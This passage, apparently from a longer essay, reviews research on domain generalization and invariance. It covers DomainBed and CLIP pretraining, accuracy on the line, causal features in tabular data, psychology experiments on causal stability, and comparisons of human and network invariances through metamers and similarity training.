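The networks that learned from photographs in DomainBed had already trained on ImageNet. More recent work starts from much larger models such as CLIP, which learns to match hundreds of millions of images with their captions. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the recent progress on DomainBed comes from this earlier training.

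They took a version of CLIP and measured how closely it matched each test picture with the words "a photo of a" followed by the correct label. They did this before any training on DomainBed. The match predicted quite well whether a model would classify the picture correctly after training on the other environments. It was a better predictor than whether the pretraining data contained a similar picture. They then divided the test pictures into well matched and poorly matched ones and averaged the accuracy over five datasets:

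| | Well matched | Poorly matched | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with no further training | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary training | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Trained on the test environment as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

CLIPood beats ordinary training by nearly 13 points, so it is no longer true that nothing does. But CLIPood works by keeping the model close to its pretrained state. CORAL, the only method in the comparison that makes features alike across the training environments, did slightly worse than ordinary training. Ordinary training, in turn, did worse than leaving the pretrained model alone.

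Captions record how people describe pictures, so a model that has learned from hundreds of millions of them has a lot of evidence about what people call a car. The pretraining never uses the boundaries between environments. A defender of invariance could still say that the web amounts to a huge number of environments, and that the model has learned whatever holds across them. That may be right, but the model would then have learned it from the variety of the data.

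In many of the poorly matched pictures, the surroundings overshadow the labelled object. Some pictures labelled "car" mainly show historical architecture, and some labelled "bed" show a whole room decorated for a child. A person captioning one of the car pictures might well write "an old church". Part of the shortfall on these pictures may therefore come from disagreement about the picture's main subject, as with the angler and the tench, rather than from a failure to recognize the labelled object.

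Wildlife cameras are a clearer failure. On the poorly matched pictures from Terra Incognita, ordinary training reached 16.5% and the best combination of methods 24.9%, while a model that had also trained on pictures from the test location reached 83.2%. (*Terra Incognita* was also the dataset where a small animal in a big landscape did not lower the match, so the surroundings can't be the whole explanation.)

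*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends removing the advantage models get from pretraining with labels, by training them from scratch or pretraining them without labels. It also recommends that each test use several unseen environments.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a comparison like DomainBed for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on six datasets with nine methods, including ordinary training. The best specialized method scored 66.6% at judging the sentiment of video clips, compared with 65.6% for ordinary training. The scores were 64.9% and 59.8% for recognizing what people are doing in an unfamiliar kitchen from video and sound, and 78.2% and 69.9% for diagnosing faults in motors.

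Dong and colleagues call the overall gains marginal. An eight-point gain on the motors seems more than marginal, but the method that came first on the kitchen videos came last on the motors, behind ordinary training. One of the nine methods, JAT, trains its features so that the environment an input came from can't be identified from them. It beat ordinary training on all three of these tasks, by 0.5 to 3.2 points.

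Another test used a dataset in which humans, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions. With video and sound, the best method recognized 71% of the actions when it wasn't trained on that type of performer, compared with 93% for a model that was. People seldom need special training to see that a cartoon dog is doing what a person does, so these methods mostly haven't found what people recognize as common to both.

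### Accuracy on the line

These results could mean that spurious features are less of a problem than the cows and camels example suggests. Suppose we train many models on the same data and plot each model's accuracy in the training environments against its accuracy in a new environment. If the models differed mainly in how much they relied on a spurious feature, the ones that relied on it most would do best in training and worst in the new environment, so the points would slope downwards. On most benchmarks the points slope upwards and lie close to a straight line, which researchers call accuracy on the line.

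Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, give the usual definition. For some number a and a small tolerance ε, every model must satisfy

|Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy in training environments) − a × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(accuracy in new environment)| ≤ ε

Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. Its inverse turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2, which stretches the scale near the top, where improvements are hard to get. If a is positive, the line slopes upwards, so improving accuracy in the old environments is a simple way to improve it in new ones.

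Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) draw a different conclusion in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most benchmarks contain no shift that makes a model score worse for using a spurious feature, so a method can't score better by removing it. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, states the condition for a useful test. In the new environment, the non-causal correlations must either reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

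We can write the condition in symbols for a simple version of the cows and camels. Let the label y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equal numbers of each. Shape equals y × c plus noise, everywhere. Grass equals y × g plus noise in training and y × g′ plus noise in the new environment. If all the noise is normal with variance 1, the most accurate rule in training weights shape by c and grass by g. Its accuracy in the new environment is

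Φ((c<sup>2</sup> + g × g′) / √(c<sup>2</sup> + g<sup>2</sup>))

while the accuracy of shape alone is Φ(c). Dropping the grass therefore helps only if

g × g′ < c × (√(c<sup>2</sup> + g<sup>2</sup>) − c)

If c and g are both 1, this means that g′ must be below about 0.41:

| Strength of grass in the new environment (g′) | Shape and grass | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 84% |
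| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 (uninformative) | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (reversed) | 50% | 84% |

In the second row, grass is spurious by the usual definition because it is unstable, but it is still worth using. A method that correctly identified and discarded grass would score five points lower and appear to have failed.

Colored MNIST meets the condition by design when the reversed environment is held out, but the photograph datasets were not designed to meet it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves wrote that, except in Colored MNIST, changing the environment in DomainBed alters the pictures but probably not the relation between picture and label. *OoD-Bench* (2022) similarly distinguishes shifts in diversity, where the new environment contains different kinds of picture, from shifts in correlation, where a familiar feature goes with a different label. Going from photographs to sketches is a shift in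 diversity, because sketching a horse changes how it looks but does not make the label "dog" more likely.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most still had accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy in the training environment also tended to have higher accuracy in new ones. Only a few datasets seemed suitable for testing whether a model relies on spurious features. The team suggests looking for unplanned events, such as a pandemic, that disturb existing correlations. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI that researchers tend to assume standard training on very large datasets is enough, but that some critical applications need more protection against spurious correlations.

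On this argument, IRM could fail to help on DomainBed even if it worked as intended. But that isn't evidence that IRM did work, and there are theoretical reasons to think it often doesn't. The argument also leaves open how often correlations reverse in ordinary use, which a benchmark chosen for its reversals can't measure. If they seldom reverse, people who only want accurate predictions are right to keep using features such as grass.

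### Opposite trends within one test set

An upward line can also hide a large number of examples that slope the other way. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for such examples as follows:

1. Train many different models, up to 4,200 for one dataset, on the same training environments.
2. Record which test examples each model gets right.
3. Search for a set of test examples, of a chosen size, on which the models that do better in training do worse.
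4. Check whether the trend holds for models that played no part in the search.

The table gives the largest set they found for each dataset in which the correlation was clearly negative (−0.3 or lower).

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest set with a reverse trend | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
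| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the test examples and −0.60 over the selected 77%. The signs can differ because gains on the other 23% can outweigh losses on the selected examples. If a better model loses one point of accuracy on the selected examples and gains ten points on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

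Searching thousands of pictures for an odd pattern will usually turn one up, so the controls matter. Randomly chosen sets kept the strong upward trend. Sets of the pictures that models most often got wrong had almost no trend, which suggests that the search wasn't just collecting hard cases. The reverse trend weakened but didn't disappear when the search and the check used models from different network families.

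It is less certain that spurious features cause the trend. In the X-ray data, the selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race, some conditions of the lung lining, and whether they had support devices. These differences are consistent with a model that had learned to rely on devices, but also with other explanations. For the ordinary photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues used other AI models to describe what the selected ones had in common, and the descriptions were inconsistent.

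Differences in labelling could also make the points slope downwards, without any spurious feature. If annotators in the new environment used a label differently, a model that had learned the old usage well would get more of the new labels wrong. This could happen with "No finding" on an X-ray, since hospitals may differ about what is worth reporting. Labelling errors could have the same effect if they followed a pattern. Teterwak and colleagues discarded 12.4% of the pictures in VLCS because too many of those pictures were mislabelled. The selected set for VLCS covers 30%, so errors could explain some of that set but probably not all.

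### Causes in tabular records

Surveys and medical records, unlike photographs, have named columns, and people can say which of these they believe to be causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024) used 16 such datasets in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* to test whether models that use only causes perform better in new environments. The tasks included predicting income, voting, unemployment, diabetes and death in hospital.

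They sorted the features of each dataset using published research. For diabetes, where the environments were racial groups, they counted education, sex, marital status and past smoking as causes. They called obesity and diet arguably causal, because a diabetes diagnosis also changes how people eat and what they weigh. They treated high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within statistical error, in both the training environments and the new one. Models that used the broader set of arguable causes likewise did at least as well as those that used the narrow set. Effects alone were almost useless, but adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that included effects.

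Some of this gap arose because the causal models had less information. For predicting death in hospital, Nastl and Hardt counted only five of the 7,491 features as definite causes. In seven of the tasks, the models restricted to causes did little more than give the most common answer every time. The causal models were supposed to make up for their lower accuracy by losing less of it when the environment changed. They didn't, and in seven tasks the models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy.

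Methods that search for stable relations did no better than ordinary models that used the hand-picked, arguable causes. Nastl and Hardt could run IRM and four related methods on eight of the tasks, and none of the five beat those models on any task. ICP, which reports only variables that belong to every stable set, returned any causes in just one of the six tasks where they tried it. Given its guarantee, we would expect this when the environments are uninformative or the target's own equation changes.

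In one task, predicting whether pupils answer questions correctly, models did better in the new environment when they weren't given the feature that records which skill the question tests. This is odd because the skill is about as clear a cause of a right answer as any feature in the study.

As a partial explanation for their results, Nastl and Hardt argue that if the environments are positive reweightings of one another, the most accurate classifier in one is the most accurate in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, or if the features fully determine the target, but not of reweighting in general, as the reversal of color in Colored MNIST shows. Their explanation therefore assumes that the relation between all the features and the target is already fairly stable in these records.

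Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make almost the same point, but as a criticism, in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They reexamined plots in Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the target changes between environments. In the income data, birthplace and race counted as causes but were among the least stable features. The same was true of age and two kinds of disability in data on public health insurance. For many features that didn't count as causes, the relation hardly changed.

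A causal mechanism is supposed to stay the same, so Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were sorted wrongly or unmeasured factors interfered. They also simulated a target that depends on one causal feature and several others. The model with all the features did better when the others kept their relation to the target, and the causal model did better when that relation reversed. However, their equation lets the other features help produce the target, so the simulation compares stable features with unstable ones rather than causal with non-causal ones.

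The reply doesn't show that people can get stable predictions by listing causes. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists seldom expect causal relations to hold everywhere. Smaller classes improved teaching in Tennessee, for example, but did much less in California. Together, the two papers suggest that in ordinary records, the features experts regard as causes overlap only loosely with those that stay stable. This weakens the case for inferring in practice that an invariant feature is causal, though the theorems behind that inference still hold under their assumptions.

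A better test would use data in which a correlation that a model is likely to learn fails in another environment. Nastl and Hardt mention predicting who will die of pneumonia outside hospital. In some hospital records, patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia because doctors treated them more intensively. Among people at home, the relation would presumably reverse, and a model that had learned to associate asthma with lower risk would be dangerous.

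Even if causal features clearly did better on such a task, we would learn little about concepts. Birthplace isn't part of what "income" means, but using it to predict income doesn't mean a model has the wrong concept. These models predict something that the records define separately, whereas a classifier of cow photographs has to learn from the labels what counts as a cow.

### Accuracy and the features behind it

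For photographs, all these benchmarks score a model by the share of pictures on which its answer matches a label people supplied. Two models can get the same score using different features. Teterwak and colleagues noticed that when CLIP matched a picture with its label extremely well, the picture often contained related text. CLIP can read, so it could classify a clipboard by the word printed on it. They removed these pictures because they wanted to test visual recognition, but only a small fraction of the pictures could be identified this way.

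Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention that AI systems can tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, using a feature of the image that people have not been able to see. If a model relied on such a feature to classify X-rays, a radiologist checking its answers would have no reason to suspect this as long as the answers were right.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* that the usual evaluations don't show why a method does badly, and they divide its error into components that do. This helps to find faults in training. It can't help with a model that makes few errors, which is the most important case for telling whether a model has learned a concept or a good substitute for it.

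When grass has a strength of 0.7 in the new environment, the classifier that uses it scores five points higher on a benchmark than the one that uses shape alone. When the relationship between grass and the label reverses, the shape classifier scores higher, which reveals the other's reliance on grass. The scores therefore show which classifier relies on grass only when the shift is harmful, and even a harmful shift exposes only the features it disturbs. If cows in the new environment also wore yellow ear tags, the benchmark would not reveal a reliance on the tags.

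## Experiments with people and comparisons with machines

A classifier that relies on ear tags has made a mistake only if people wouldn't rely on them too. Psychologists can test what people rely on by changing one thing at a time and asking for their judgement. Their experiments suggest that people care about stability when they decide what causes what. There is much less evidence that stability determines what people mean by their words, or that a network trained to ignore certain changes ends up ignoring what people ignore.

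### Causes that act the same way everywhere

The psychologist Patricia Cheng argues in *Humans' Invariance Assumption*, a post on The Brains Blog, that people have to assume some invariance to learn about causes. If a causal relation changed between when someone learned it and when they applied it, the knowledge would be useless. On Cheng's theory, people therefore assume by default that a cause has the same strength in every context, even if the other causes differ.

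"The same strength" needs a definition when the outcome either happens or doesn't. Suppose a medicine gives some people headaches. In one town, 20% of people have a headache without the medicine and 60% have one with it. Cheng measures the strength of a cause by how often it produces the effect in people who wouldn't otherwise have had it:

strength = (rate with the cause − rate without it) / (1 − rate without it)

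Here the strength is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. In a second town, 60% of people have headaches for other reasons. If the medicine acts in the same way there, and independently of the other causes, it should give a headache to half of the remaining 40%. Other ideas of sameness lead to different predictions:

| What stays the same | Headaches with the medicine in the second town |
|---|---|
| Causal strength | 80% |
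| Increase in percentage points | 100% |
| Increase in the odds, as in logistic regression | 90% |

Cheng objects that logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, leaves out the assumption people make. Woodward's reply to the post describes an experiment that Mimi Liljeholm and Cheng published in 2007 on when people consider a cause to be the same in different contexts. People's judgements followed causal strength rather than the difference in percentage points. When the strength varied between contexts, they inferred that something in the background was interacting with the cause.

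IRM requires a different kind of invariance. Among people who took the medicine, the chance of a headache is 60% in one town and 80% in the other. If the medicine were the only feature in the data, IRM and ICP would both reject it as unstable. Someone who reasons as Cheng describes would say the medicine does the same thing in both towns. IRM and ICP could reach that conclusion only if the data also recorded the other causes of headaches.

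Cheng also thinks that people revise their concepts to make causal relations more stable. If an outcome differs clearly from what they expected, they have a reason to look for a better description of the cause, as researchers did when they split total cholesterol into two kinds. This may be the best psychological argument that invariance shapes shared concepts, because people who live in the same world should often revise in the same direction. But there is usually more than one way to restore stability. Woodward mentions changing the variables and adding a term for how they combine. Someone who discovers that some coffee doesn't keep people awake could start thinking in terms of caffeine or keep the concept of coffee and make an exception for decaf, and most people seem to do both.

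### Stable relations as better causes

Woodward adds in another post, *Invariance*, that a generalization can be fairly invariant without being anything like a law of nature. If so, people might prefer the more stable of two relations even when neither holds everywhere. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, tested this with 182 Americans, who imagined that they were scientists on a fictional planet. One of the scenarios concerned lizard-like animals called zelmos, which might get sore antennas from eating yona plants:

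1. In a first study of 200 zelmos, eating yonas raised the rate of sore antennas by about 40 percentage points.
2. In a second study of 400 zelmos, half of the animals drank salty water and half drank fresh water because of a mix-up between assistants.
3. In the stable version of the story, yonas raised the rate by 36 points in one group and 38 in the other. In the unstable version, they raised it by 83 points with salty water and by 1 point with fresh water.
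4. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that eating yonas causes sore antennas.

The average effect was about the same in both versions, and slightly larger in the unstable one, but participants still agreed less with the causal claim when the relation was unstable. Stability accounted for 48% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the design didn't explain, which is a large effect for psychology. It didn't matter whether the claim was about zelmos in general or about one called Timmy.

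The unstable relation also held for fewer animals, so participants might have been responding to the number of animals instead of the instability. In a second experiment, with 393 people, the animals for which yonas had an effect made up 30%, 50% or 70% of the population. If people had been counting animals, the instability should have mattered less to them as this share rose, but it didn't reliably do so. Stability had a smaller effect than before, accounting for 17% of the variation, but the effect appeared at all three levels.

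In the third experiment, 201 people read a realistic report that a vitamin supplement, folate, had doubled average bone density. Some read that it worked equally well for people with either variant of a certain gene, and the rest read that it worked for only one variant. The first group was about half a standard deviation more willing to say that folate increases bone density. They were also more willing to consider taking it themselves, but no more interested in a free brochure or in joining a trial.

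Vasilyeva and colleagues conclude that people may treat stable relations as better guides to action, even when the expected benefit is equal. A simpler explanation is that people prefer a certain benefit to a gamble with the same average. If folate works for only half of the people and still doubles average bone density, it must triple it in those it helps. Someone who mainly wants to avoid fragile bones has good reason to prefer a certain doubling to an even chance of tripling or no change. The researchers also excluded 119 of the original 320 participants for failing a memory check.

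These experiments support the step from invariant to causal as a description of how people judge. They don't test the step from causal to meaning, because participants never had to say what makes something a zelmo.

The preference for stability may also take time to develop. In *It Depends*, Vasilyeva, Murphy and colleagues studied 141 children aged four to seven and found that their reliance on stability changed with age when they explained events or chose how to intervene. Cheng, though, writes that even preschool children seem to assume that causes act the same way across contexts.

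### Adding the circumstances

People can keep an unstable relation by adding the circumstances in which it holds. "Yonas cause sore antennas in zelmos that drink salty water" applies to fewer animals than the claim without the condition, but it is a better guide to when antennas will get sore. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that philosophers have used "stability" for two different virtues. Breadth is the range of circumstances in which a claim holds, and guidance is how well it lets us predict where the relation will hold. IRM can add the condition only if the data record which water each animal drank. Otherwise it has to leave yonas out of its predictor.

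Some recordings from monkeys suggest that brains also keep track of circumstances. The textbook chapter *Generalization, geometry, and causality* describes an experiment by Bernardi and colleagues (2020), in which monkeys chose one of two responses to each picture. The rewarded response depended on a context that switched every 50 to 70 trials. In the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex, the pattern of activity that separated the two choices was nearly parallel in the two contexts, as if the brain had shifted the whole arrangement without changing its shape.

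The chapter presents this as a sign that these brain areas are suited to finding invariant predictors. It derives the prediction by relaxing IRM so that each context can have its own weights, with a penalty for weights far from the average. The relaxation matters because the right response to a picture depended on the context, so a strict search for invariance would have discarded the picture unless it also had access to the context. The monkeys kept using both the picture and the context. But we would also expect parallel patterns from any system that, for whatever reason, stores the context separately from everything else.

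### Function, origin and norms

People sometimes favor one cause over another because of what someone intended. Vasilyeva and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a person keeps music playing by preventing someone else from unplugging a power cord. Participants were more inclined to call this person a cause of the music if the act was deliberate than if it was accidental. Tania Lombrozo, who ran the experiment, suggested that stability could explain the difference. Someone who wants the music on would probably have found another way to protect the cord, whereas an accident could easily not have happened.

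Norms are harder to explain in this way. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors aren't. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. People tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant didn't. Yet each of them removed one pen, so the two acts don't differ in how stably they lead to a shortage.

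A defender of stability could reply that the assistant's act was normal and the professor's was not, so people consider what would have happened if the professor had behaved normally. Vasilyeva and colleagues do define stability partly by whether a relation holds in circumstances that people regard as "normal" or "important". On that definition, though, norms help determine which circumstances count, much as Nozick needed to know which transformations were admissible.

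A thing's purpose can also matter more than its appearance. In the 1980s Frank Keil told children stories in which people altered an animal or an object. In one story, doctors made a raccoon look and smell like a skunk, and older children said it was still a raccoon. In another, someone turned a coffeepot into a bird feeder, and children said it was now a bird feeder. Neither answer is easy to learn from ordinary photographs. Black fur with a white stripe goes with being a skunk almost everywhere, so comparing countries would do little to stop a system from relying on the fur. The children could answer because they had some idea of what makes an animal the kind it is, and they applied it to a case that hardly ever occurs.

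### Variants of ordinary concepts

People who agree about raccoons in stories like these may still think of raccoons quite differently. In the study of animals and politicians described earlier, Marti and colleagues also estimated how many versions of each concept people held. They grouped participants by their answers, using a statistical model that adds a group only if the better fit justifies the extra complexity. The model allowed for inconsistency in people's answers to repeated questions.

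With roughly 90 people per concept, the model produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, the researchers used ecologists' method for estimating the number of unseen species, which relies on how many species turned up only once or a few times. The estimates went up to about 50 versions of a single concept. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians. When the researchers grouped people by which adjectives they applied, they found 6 to 11 groups for the animals and 6 to 16 for the politicians.

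People's guesses about agreement suggested that they had little idea of this variation. Most believed they were in the majority even when hardly anyone else had given the same answer.

The number of versions depends on the questions, so it shouldn't be taken too literally. Asking whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin leaves open whether to compare them by size, habitat or ancestry. A person who settled on size at the start would answer consistently, and the model would count that as a different concept of a finch. Marti and colleagues repeated the questions within a single session, so the study can't distinguish a lasting difference between people from a choice someone made only for that session.

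The average agreement of 50% between two random people is also hard to interpret. On a question with two answers, random pairs match about half the time even if opinion is evenly divided, and more often if it isn't. The study reports only 33% agreement for one concept, so it must have used a stricter measure than simple matching.

People agree much more when the task is to recognize where one category ends and another begins. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) showed 473 people sets of three pictures and asked which was the odd one out. They then compared each person's choice with the one most other people made. Guessing would match the majority a third of the time.

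| Pictures in the set | Match with the majority |
|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 62% |
| Things from the same category | 66% |
| Sets that test a category boundary | 89% |

This fits the earlier distinction between agreeing on labels and agreeing on which features matter. Marti and colleagues mention older studies, such as William Labov's work on cups and bowls, in which people disagreed mostly about atypical examples. A cow on a beach is an ordinary cow in an unusual place, so people would probably agree that it is a cow.

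### Agreement across languages

All the participants in the study by Marti and colleagues lived in the United States. If people in very different societies divided the world in the same way, that would be stronger evidence that the world or the human body leads everyone to the same concepts.

Color is the best-studied case. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 unwritten languages named 330 colored chips. The languages differed in how many basic color words they had, but Paul Kay and Terry Regier found in 2003 that the color categories clustered around similar points in color space far more than they would by chance. People everywhere have similar eyes, which probably explains a good part of the clustering.

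Word meanings in general converge less across languages. In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (2020), Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan compared 1,010 meanings across 41 languages. For each pair of languages, they checked whether words close in meaning in one had translations close in meaning in the other. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations matched best, while those for natural kinds, artifacts and common actions matched much less well. Languages matched better when their speakers lived near each other, shared a history or had similar cultures.

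Natural kinds did badly, which is surprising because Boyd's theory predicts the most agreement there. But the study measured which words have related meanings, not which things people apply them to. Where people worship cows, the word for "cow" will be related to different words than it is where people mostly eat them. Speakers in both places could still point to the same animals. So the result is compatible with broad agreement on labels, but like the odd-one-out data, it suggests that people agree less on everything else.

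### Images that only a network can recognize

Researchers can also compare people with networks by finding out which changes each of them ignores. In color vision, two lights are metamers if they are physically different but look identical. A mixture of red and green light can look just like pure yellow light because it has the same effect on the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks:

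1. Give the network a natural image and record the activity at one of its stages.
2. Start again from random noise, and adjust the pixels little by little until they produce nearly the same activity at that stage.
3. Check that the network puts the new image in the same category as the original.
4. Show the new image to people, who choose one of 16 categories.

If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should be able to recognize its metamers. Researchers tested this with ten standard image networks. Metamers from the early stages looked much like the originals, but people did little better than guessing on those from the late stages, many of which looked like noise. Two networks trained to recognize spoken words failed in the same way, with metamers that sounded like noise.

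A network that relies on grass is sensitive to something people ignore, and invariance training is aimed at this fault. A network with unrecognizable metamers has a different fault, because it is insensitive to something people need in order to recognize the object. IRM's condition does nothing to prevent this, since it tests only whether the retained features have a stable relation to the label in the training environments. A network could meet the condition perfectly and still have the same features for a cow as for a patch of noise that no camera would produce.

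Feather and colleagues tested several kinds of training that encourage invariance. Some networks learned without labels, by giving similar features to different crops and alterations of the same picture. Others learned from pictures repainted in many styles, which makes texture a less reliable guide than shape. This resembles showing cows on many backgrounds. In both cases, people still couldn't recognize most of the late-stage metamers.

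Adversarial training helped more. It changes each training picture slightly, in a way chosen to fool the network, and trains the network to still give the original label. People recognized the metamers of these networks much more often, though still less often than natural pictures. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit.

However, robustness itself doesn't seem to make metamers recognizable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted such changes best didn't have significantly more recognizable metamers. Recognizability also didn't correlate significantly with how well a network handled unfamiliar kinds of image, such as line drawings and silhouettes (the correlations were −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks). This matters for domain generalization, where researchers often treat good performance in a new environment as evidence that a network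 has found the right features.

One result is more encouraging for the idea that learners converge. Other networks mostly couldn't recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers either, and people tended to recognize metamers better when other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the mismatch comes from quirks of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), which builds on their work, attributes the quirks to both the training data and the network's design. The differences that several networks all ignore may therefore be closer to the ones people ignore, as we would expect from the natural abstraction hypothesis.

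The way researchers make the images affects the result. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) shows that different procedures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, and that a procedure designed to find mismatches almost always finds some. Feather and colleagues started from noise and deliberately did nothing to make the images look natural. When they added a preference for smooth images, people recognized more of them, though far from all. So unrecognizable metamers prove that a network has some invariances people lack, but not that people lack most of its invariances.

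People might have private metamers too, but nobody can check, because making a metamer requires complete access to the system's responses. Feather and colleagues think such quirks aren't inevitable, since changes to a network's training or design can remove many of them. The networks they tested are small and old compared with today's, so the experiment is better evidence about these training methods than about current systems.

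### Training on human similarity judgements

If the aim is a network that groups things as people do, a more direct approach is to train it on how people group things. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Take a large pretrained image model and adjust its features so that it predicts people's odd-one-out choices for pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, including how uncertain the choices are.
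2. Use this adjusted model, the teacher, to sort the ImageNet pictures into broad clusters.
3. Draw sets of three pictures, two from one cluster and one from another, and record how similar the teacher finds each pair.
4. Train other networks to reproduce these similarities, with a penalty for moving too far from what they had already learned.

The teacher makes it possible to produce as many judgements as the training needs, which would be far too expensive to collect from people. The researchers then tested the networks on the new odd-one-out questions from the 473 participants:

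| Pictures in the set | Networks before | Networks after | Match between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Sets that test a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before the training, the networks were weakest at comparing broadly different things. One of them, for example, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, color or background, but after the training it placed lizards near other animals. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On the broadest comparisons, it had hardly been related to how long people took to answer, but after the training the correlation was about 0.5.

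In two rows of the table, some networks match people better than people match each other. This is possible because the score compares each answer with the majority's. A network that always predicted the majority's answer would score 100%, though it might not answer like any single person. Most individuals would score lower because they disagree with the majority on some questions. If a population contains a dozen versions of a concept, training on pooled judgements will produce something like their average, which may be a concept nobody has. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that people's representations may vary between individuals and cultures.

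The training also made the networks more robust. They became more accurate on all the tests in which the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a category, and gained up to 9.5 points on a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong. When they had only one labelled example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. The researchers say the gains are comparable to those of methods designed to improve robustness. Some of the improvement may come from learning from a larger model, since the teacher was a strong network before anyone adjusted it.

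There is some evidence that learning what people find similar makes a network more stable in new conditions. The metamer experiments give no comparable reason to expect that a network that is stable in new conditions will share people's invariances.

More data and language provide only limited help. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that Google has since replaced. They did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better image networks before the special training, but clearly worse than the same networks after it.

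### Whether invariance training leads to human explanations

IRM trains models by comparing environments, but none of the networks in these experiments learned that way. The most direct test of whether such training brings a model closer to human judgement is *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to pick out the passage of a review that justifies its score. The chosen passage is a fair stand-in for the features the model treats as relevant, and people can judge whether it is the right one.

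Chang and colleagues' main example is a beer review with separate passages on appearance, smell and taste, followed by an overall verdict. A reader asked to explain the score for smell would point to the passage about smell. But beers that smell good also tend to taste good and to get a good verdict, so a model that looks for the passage that best predicts the score may choose the one on smell, the one on taste or the verdict. They suggest using different brands of beer as environments.

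They show why this could work with a small calculation. Suppose that each passage is simply positive or negative and agrees with the smell score 90% of the time. For a second brand, the only change is that 60% of the smell passages are positive instead of 50%. The chance of a positive smell score is then:

| Positive passage | First brand | Second brand |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 90% | 90% |
| Taste | 90% | 91% |
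| Overall verdict | 90% | 93% |

Only the smell passage has the same relation to the score for both brands. The differences are small, so detecting them reliably would take a lot of reviews.

The method uses a selector to choose a passage and two predictors to guess the score from it. The first predictor sees only the passage, while the second also knows the environment. The selector learns to choose passages that predict the score well but give the second predictor no advantage. This is the independence requirement that Lopez-Paz states for classification.

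Chang and colleagues tested the method on review datasets with known false correlations. They report that it avoided those correlations better than the usual approach, which maximizes predictive power, and that its choices agreed better with human judgements. This is evidence that invariance can move a model towards the features people consider relevant. But the researchers knew which correlations were false, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform in environments nobody chose for the purpose.

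That problem arose in *Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024), which included the method in a comparison on ERASER, a collection of texts in which people have marked the relevant passages. ERASER has no environments, so the paper used an automatic procedure to split each dataset in two. Any result therefore depends partly on how good that split was.

The method could also have the same problem as with the word "biscuit". If fans of one brand scored a pleasant aroma more strictly than fans of another, that difference could lead the method to reject the smell passage, even though every reader would choose it.

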